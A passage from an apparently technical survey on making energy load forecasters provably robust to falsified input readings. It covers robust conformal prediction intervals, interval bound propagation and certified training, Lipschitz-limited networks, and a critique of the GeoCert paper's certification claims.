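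The attack in the last column needs no gradients. It scales the whole input window up or down until the forecast error is just below the threshold of the forecast-error alarm. With the same alarm, PGD with a small step size produced much lower errors of 0.0692, 8.89 and 379.5. The river figure is below the clean error of 10.62, so PGD's search probably failed there, unless the test windows differed. The table reports the rescaling attack only for the ordinary models, so the trained models' robustness to it is unknown.

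An alarm alone may also allow an unlimited shift. In some state-space models, an attacker can push the hidden state ever further while the signal that the alarm monitors stays small, and one of the trained encoders had the property that makes this possible. A certificate should therefore also include a cap on each reading.

### How an attack breaks a prediction interval

The guarantees so far limit how far the forecast moves. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true outcome with a stated probability, 1 − α. Conformal prediction builds one from past errors. The operator collects n errors from data not used in training, sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 errors and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest. If that error is 200 MW, the interval is the forecast ± 200 MW.

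The interval contains the outcome with at least 90% probability if the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. *ConfGuard* (2026), which applies the method to windows of sensor data, notes that a deliberate change to the input violates this assumption and removes the guarantee.

An attacker can shift the forecast of the linear forecaster from the first section by up to 80 MW. If the attacker always pushes it away from the true load, the interval contains the outcome only when the clean error is at most 120 MW. With normally distributed errors, coverage falls from 90% to 68%. Widening the interval to ±280 MW restores 90% coverage.

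Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea to neural networks, using bound propagation to find the extra width. Their regression model predicts a lower and an upper limit, and conformal prediction adjusts both by an amount q based on past errors. They make the result robust in two ways:

- At forecast time, a verifier finds the lowest possible lower limit and the highest possible upper limit around the received window. The interval widens most when the model is most sensitive.
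- At calibration time, a verifier finds the largest possible error for each past window, and q comes from those errors. Live forecasts then need no verifier, but changing the perturbation set means calibrating again.

They tested both on small simulations of agents moving in two dimensions. The model uses the starting positions to predict the total reward over five steps. The table gives coverage and average interval width under a one-step attack that changes each input by up to 0.04. The target coverage appears to be 90%, as in their image tests.

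| Task | Ordinary | Verified at forecast time | Verified at calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 74.5%, width 0.490 | 98.5%, width 0.855 | 96.6%, width 0.806 |
| Spread | 76.8%, width 0.612 | 99.1%, width 0.992 | 97.7%, width 1.054 |
| Push | 84.1%, width 0.652 | 96.1%, width 0.800 | 92.4%, width 0.795 |

Robust intervals were 22% to 74% wider here, and 5% to 26% wider when the inputs could change by only 0.01. The high coverage suggests that they were wider than this attack required, though some of the extra width might have been needed against a stronger attack. The networks were small to medium-sized and had no adversarial training. Jeary and colleagues expect that adversarial training would make the bounds tighter.

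Smoothing can also make prediction intervals robust to attack. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy run per forecast and states that its guarantee applies to regression. Coverage is a probability, so the formula for Gaussian noise limits how far an attack can lower it. To keep 90% coverage under attack at R = σ, the operator calibrates for 98.9%. At R = 2.6σ, the calibration target rises to 99.995%, which requires at least 19,200 past errors, or more than two years of hourly data. The paper calls its guarantee very conservative.

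An operator who prefers narrow intervals can keep the ordinary ones and calculate how far their coverage could fall under attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives lower limits on coverage for all attack sizes at once. For the linear forecaster, the limit for an 80 MW attack is the 68% given above.

### What dependence between hours does to the promise

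Energy forecast errors aren't exchangeable. A forecast that is too low at 3 pm is probably too low at 4 pm too, and last winter's errors are a poor guide to errors during a heatwave. Conformal intervals can still work well in practice. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites a study by Kath and Ziel in which nominal 90% intervals contained 89.5% to 90.3% of electricity prices. Intervals from an alternative method based on quantile regression were narrower but contained only 80.9%. Both results are from unaltered data, and the same paper warns that electricity prices strain the assumption of exchangeability.

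Coverage is also an average over all hours. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that this applies to robust intervals too, and that a guarantee for each input is impossible without strong assumptions. A 90% interval may miss 876 hours a year, and these could all fall within five weeks of extreme weather. An attacker who tampers with 88 hours could cause misses in all of them without violating the guarantee.

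Separate 90% intervals for each hour guarantee much less than 90% coverage for a whole day. If the hours were independent, all 24 outcomes would fall inside their intervals on only 8% of days. Calibrating each hour's interval for 1 − 0.1/24, or about 99.6%, guarantees 90% coverage for the day if the days are exchangeable, but it requires at least 239 past days and makes the intervals about 74% wider if errors are normally distributed. *TRACE-CRC* (2026) describes methods that avoid some of the extra width by modeling how the errors in different hours are related. Intervals for totals need to be calibrated separately. The forecaster in *SAGA* (2026) has a formal guarantee for each year it predicts, but only test results support its intervals for the lifetime total.

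A simpler option is to use one error per day, such as the largest hourly error or the error in the daily total, peak or steepest ramp. The proof by Jeary and colleagues works for any error measure that a verifier can bound from above, so the operator could calibrate on the worst possible daily error under attack. This would give a robust interval for the whole day with no split between hours. It would still assume that days are exchangeable, but seasons and heatwaves break that assumption.

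Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops that assumption. It widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a success, so the long-run share of misses approaches the target even if the data change or someone attacks them. It doesn't guarantee coverage on any particular day, and it needs true outcomes.

If an attacker can falsify the recorded loads as well, the past errors become unreliable. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* also provides certificates for this case. A simple precaution is to use a larger error from the sorted list. If up to 10 of the 999 past errors could be false, the 910th smallest recorded error is at least as large as the 900th smallest true error.

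## Training for tighter guarantees and what it costs in accuracy

A certificate can be too wide to use even when the forecaster is stable, because neither ordinary nor adversarial training optimizes for tight bounds. Ordinary training reduces error on clean data, and adversarial training reduces error on the damaging inputs its search finds.

This problem is worst for interval bound propagation (IBP), because it adds up effects that partly cancel in the real network. Suppose every layer has 100 active ReLUs, and the weights are all the same size but have random signs. With one hidden layer, IBP's range is about 12 times too wide, and each further hidden layer multiplies that factor by 10, so it passes 1,000 with three hidden layers. Trained weights aren't random, so real factors will differ, but adversarial training that halves a network's true sensitivity does little to offset a factor that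 large.

### Training on the certified range

IBP consists of simple operations with usable gradients, so its output range can go straight into the training loss. Let the range be [l, u] and the true value y. As in Xu and Teng's training, the largest squared error is at one of the two ends:

certified loss = max((u − y)², (l − y)²).

For the small network in the section on feedforward forecasters, IBP gave a range of 0.50 to 0.68. If the true value is 0.60, the squared errors at the upper and lower ends are 0.08² = 0.0064 and 0.10² = 0.0100, and the loss is the larger of these, 0.0100. One unit is 10,000 MW, so the error of 0.10 is 1,000 MW, compared with 200 MW on the clean inputs.

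No allowed input causes an error of 1,000 MW. The true lowest forecast is 0.54, so the worst error is 800 MW, at the upper end. But the weight update is still based on the lower end, where the bound is loose.

The loss also equals (|c − y| + r)², where c is the centre of the range and r is half its width. For a linear forecaster, IBP is exact and the loss equals the adversarial loss derived earlier. For a network, r includes the looseness of the bound, so training can lower the loss by making the network easier to bound.

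In the example, the second ReLU gives zero on the clean inputs but could rise to 0.1, which lowers the bottom of the range by 0.06. If training removes that unit, the range becomes 0.56 to 0.68 and the loss falls to 0.0064. The clean forecast stays at 0.62, and the certified shift halves from 1,200 to 600 MW. But removing the unit may discard useful information on other windows, where it was active.

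In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that most of the ReLUs in their image classifiers went dead during IBP training. These ReLUs output zero throughout the allowed range, which may limit what the network can learn.

They also studied why CROWN, the linear relaxation method that is usually much tighter than IBP, often gives very loose bounds on IBP-trained networks. The cause is a poor choice of bounding lines, and they prove that with suitable lines CROWN is never looser than IBP. The small network shows the same effect, since one choice of line gave CROWN an upper limit of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for IBP. Both limits are valid, so it makes sense to run both methods and keep the tighter upper and lower limits.

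### Raising the radius and mixing in clean loss

At the start of training, IBP's ranges are so wide that shrinking all the weights is the quickest way to reduce the certified loss, so the forecaster learns to ignore its inputs.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this by raising the radius gradually from zero, as in adversarial training. They also use the mixed loss

κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss,

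and lower κ from 1 to 1/2. In the example, the final mix is 0.5 · 0.0004 + 0.5 · 0.0100 = 0.0052.

*BernBRS* (2026) adjusts the training radius automatically, starting at a tenth of the target. After each pass through the data, the radius grows by 25% if at least 80% of a sample of images can be certified as correctly classified, and otherwise shrinks by 20%. Reaching the target takes at least 11 passes. A forecasting version could raise the radius whenever the average certified shift is below a chosen number of megawatts. It should take its sample from validation data, because using test images, as *BernBRS* does, lets the test set influence training.

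IBP remains at the core of all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Two newer variants combine it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack search:

- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the certified and adversarial losses. In the example, PGD finds the forecast of 0.68, so the adversarial loss is 0.0064. With a weight of 0.1 on the certified loss, the total is about 0.0068.
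- SABR uses PGD to find a damaging input and then applies IBP only to a small box around it. The resulting range is much narrower, but it no longer covers the whole perturbation set.

Neither loss is a proven limit on the worst case, so a verifier has to check the finished network over the full set.

### What certified training costs

The detailed measurements of this accuracy loss come from image classification. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that networks trained for certified robustness generally do far worse on clean data than ordinary ones. A loss in classification accuracy can't be converted to megawatts of forecast error, so these measurements can't tell us how much accuracy a forecasting model would lose.

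Published results have been too optimistic because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead, every method did worse on the test set. They also found that the simple IBP method from 2018 still gave some of the best trade-offs at the larger of two radii on one dataset, so a developer can reasonably start with IBP and try the variants later.

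Researchers have begun to use the same tools for regression. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies IBP to networks that replace slow simulations of physical systems. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds penalties based on IBP's ranges to the training loss. Neither subject is close enough to energy forecasting to show how much accuracy a forecasting model would lose in exchange for tighter guarantees.

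Xu and Teng probably provide the closest measurement of how much accuracy an energy forecaster loses through such training. They trained on exact worst cases for withheld weather inputs, which raised clean error by 13% to 14%. Training against small changes to a week of load readings could raise it by more or less than that.

### Layers with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Another approach limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. If one layer at most doubles a change and the next at most triples it, the two together multiply it by at most six. A network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can amplify any change, is therefore no larger than the product of its layers' constants. ReLUs have a constant of 1, so they don't increase this product.

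When the cap applies to each reading, a layer's constant is its largest row sum of absolute weights. In the small network, the constants are 2 for the first layer and 1.4 for the second, so their product is 2.8. Changing each input by up to 0.05 can therefore move the forecast by at most 0.14, or 1,400 MW. This bound is looser than IBP's 1,200 MW and much looser than the true maximum of 800 MW.

The product gives worse bounds as networks get deeper. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, say that the product's bounds are typically useless for ordinary networks. They get a tighter bound by considering the network's slopes only near the input in question. In the small network, the steepest response near the clean inputs is 1.6, so the bound is 1.6 · 0.05 = 0.08, which is exactly 800 MW.

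A developer can also build the limit into the model from the start. After each weight update, the software scales down any layer whose constant exceeds 1, and a fixed multiplier L at the output sets the overall limit. Every forecast is then certified to shift by at most L times the input change, without a verifier or extra computation in live use.

The loss of accuracy depends on how steep the true relationship is. Suppose a wind farm's output rises evenly from zero at 3 m/s to full capacity at 12 m/s, or about 11% of capacity per m/s, and the developer limits the forecaster to 8% per m/s. Over that range the forecast can rise by at most 72% of capacity, while the true output rises by 100%. As in the earlier temperature example, the forecast must miss by at least half the difference, or 14% of capacity, at one end of the range.

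The limit lowers the largest forecast shift that a wind speed error of 0.5 m/s can cause from 5.6% of capacity to 4%. This 1.6-point gain in stability is not worth losing 14 points of accuracy. The loss is even greater at the storm shutdown. If output drops from full capacity to zero within 1 m/s, the same limit forces an error of at least 46% of capacity on one side of the drop.

The limit on the Lipschitz constant should therefore be no lower than the steepest real response. When the change to each load reading is capped, 1 is a natural choice, because a forecast needs a constant of at least 1 to rise as much as the load when all readings rise equally. Shi and colleagues describe Lipschitz-limited networks as competitive with certified training that bounds the outputs directly, but that comparison also comes from classifiers.

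### Matching the training noise to the smoothing noise

Training a forecaster with the same noise level used in smoothing makes its outputs under noise cluster more closely, which tightens the median bound, but matching the noise levels also has a drawback that is easy to miss.

In the simplest case, the next hour's load always equals the latest reading, so the right weight on that reading is 1. Training with noise of 0.65 standard deviations lowers the weight that minimizes the training error to 1/(1 + 0.65²) ≈ 0.70. If hourly load has a standard deviation of 800 MW, the error on clean readings rises from zero to about 240 MW. A reading that is 50 MW too high now moves the forecast by 35 MW instead of 50 MW.

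Training penalizes the noise in each run, even though smoothing will later average most of it away. The developer can instead average the forecasts from several noisy copies of the input before computing the loss. With eight copies, the best weight is 0.95 and the clean error is about 40 MW, but training takes about eight times as long. A forecaster with many related readings would lose less accuracy in either case, because it can average the noise across them.

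Evidence from real forecasting models is thin. In the traffic tests by Yoon and colleagues, the smoothing noise was five times as strong as the training noise, so the results don't show how much accuracy the model would have lost if the two had matched.

### Linear parts and fewer alterable inputs

A fully linear forecaster has an exact certificate, so the only trade-off is the accuracy it gives up by being linear. *GeoCert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier forecasting results that can be used to gauge this loss. They cover many models, including iTransformer, a transformer, and DLinear, which splits each series into two parts and applies a linear formula to each. The results are mean squared errors on scaled data.

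| Data | iTransformer | DLinear | Rise in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, next 192 hours | 0.162 | 0.196 | 10% |
| Solar output, average over horizons from 16 hours to 5 days | 0.233 | 0.330 | 19% |
| Weather readings, same horizons | 0.258 | 0.265 | 1% |

These losses in accuracy are moderate for a certificate that needs no verifier. However, the results don't include DLinear's weights, and if a linear model has large weights of opposite sign, its forecast can still change a lot when its inputs are perturbed.

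A partly linear model may recover some of the lost accuracy. It could add a linear function of past loads to the output of a small network that takes temperature and calendar data as inputs. The two parts share no inputs that an attacker can alter, so the attacker can cause the worst case in both at once, and the worst case for the whole model is exactly the sum of the worst cases for the parts.

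The network's share is easy to find if temperature is the only input that can be altered. With one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs, the network's output changes slope at no more than 20 temperatures. Computing the output at those temperatures and at the two ends of the allowed range gives its exact minimum and maximum.

Removing an input that an attacker could alter tightens every kind of certificate. For example, the developer can retrain the model without an untrusted weather feed, which raises clean error but means the feed no longer has to be defended. If a second meter confirms a reading, the cap on how far that reading could be altered can be much smaller.

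### What GeoCert certifies

GeoCert is a forecasting model that is said to combine leading accuracy with formal verification at little overhead. It represents the forecast internally in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which distances grow quickly towards the edge, and produces a certificate with each forecast.

The certificate checks that one forecast by requiring a weighted sum of eight constraint violations to be below 0.1 and the forecast's distance from the set of valid forecasts to be below 0.02. Five of the constraints test whether the forecast is typical of the training data, for example whether it joins smoothly with the last reading or varies by a normal amount. None of these is a physical law such as power balance, although Zhang, Li and colleagues call them physical.

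The other three measure agreement with a target series, which appears to be the values that actually occurred. An operator can't check these measures until the forecast hours have passed.

None of this limits how far an attacker can move the forecast. If false readings raise the whole window by 40 MW and the forecast rises with it, the five typicality checks give the same result as before, because they depend only on differences, variation and correlation.

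The paper defines a certified model as one that satisfies the constraints for every small input change, but its procedure never examines other inputs. Its theorems don't prove that the constraints hold under such changes either. One describes how training converges, and another bounds constraint violations when noise is added to the finished forecast, not to the input.

The robustness test the paper describes only adds Gaussian noise to the data and does not search for damaging inputs. The reported certification rate of 92.4%, for electricity use over 96 hours, is identical to the share of forecasts that satisfied the constraints. For solar output, the average rate was only 59%.

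The comparison with α-CROWN isn't fair. α-CROWN is a verifier, so it bounds the outputs of a network that has already been trained. Yet the paper lists a forecast error and a training time for it, without saying which forecaster it was applied to. α-CROWN's task is also harder, because its bounds must hold for every input in a set.

The paper also misreports GeoCert's speed advantage over α-CROWN as "1.6 orders faster". GeoCert took 0.205 milliseconds per forecast and α-CROWN took 0.328, so GeoCert was 1.6 times faster. Elsewhere the paper gives a typical time of 8,000 to 12,000 milliseconds for methods like α-CROWN, far longer than the 0.328 it reports here.

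GeoCert's constraints seem to reduce its accuracy only slightly. On electricity use, its mean squared error was 0.147 with them and 0.144 without. The constraints make forecasts look plausible, and the five checks that don't need future values could be useful as a live alarm. A stability guarantee, however, would require a verifier to bound the whole model, starting from the raw readings.

### Choosing an operating point

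No single setting is best, so the developer should train several versions with different radii and different weights on the clean loss, then plot each version's clean error against its average certified shift. The shifts are comparable only if they are all computed for the same perturbation set, regardless of the radius used in training.

The plot should also include forecasts that are stable by construction, such as persistence and a linear model. The linear model can have several versions too, because increasing the penalty on its weights trades accuracy for stability.

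The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison. Each load reading can be wrong by up to 50 MW, and the sum in the last column is a proven limit on the average error under attack.

| Model | Clean MAE (MW) | Average certified shift (MW) | Sum (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90 | 2,400 | 2,490 |
| Certified training at ±10 MW | 120 | 420 | 540 |
| Certified training at ±25 MW | 165 | 240 | 405 |
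| Certified training at ±50 MW | 210 | 110 | 320 |
| Linear model | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Persistence | 350 | 50 | 400 |

The linear model is a better choice than the network trained at ±50 MW, even though the network's training radius matches the threat, because the linear model has a lower clean error and a smaller certified shift.

A blend of the ±10 MW network and the linear model beats the network trained at ±25 MW, although that network is more accurate than the linear model alone. With one quarter of the weight on the ±10 MW network and three quarters on the linear model, the blend has a clean MAE of at most 165 MW. Its certified shift is also at most 165 MW, compared with 240 MW for the ±25 MW network. Both limits hold because the error and shift of a weighted average cannot exceed the weighted averages of the two models' errors and shifts. Any model that lies above a straight line between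 two others on the plot can be rejected for the same reason.

The choice among the remaining models depends on the operator's reserve. If the reserve can absorb an average shift of 200 MW, the blend can include up to 35% of the ±10 MW network, which lowers the clean MAE to about 159 MW. The developer should also report the share of hours in which the certified shift exceeds the tolerance, especially at peak load.

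Checking dozens of versions with a full verifier would take too long, so Kaulen and colleagues used quick bounds to compare settings and ran the full verifier only on the best ones. On one image dataset, cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the final trade-off curves unchanged and reduced verification time for one method from 1,311 hours to 208.
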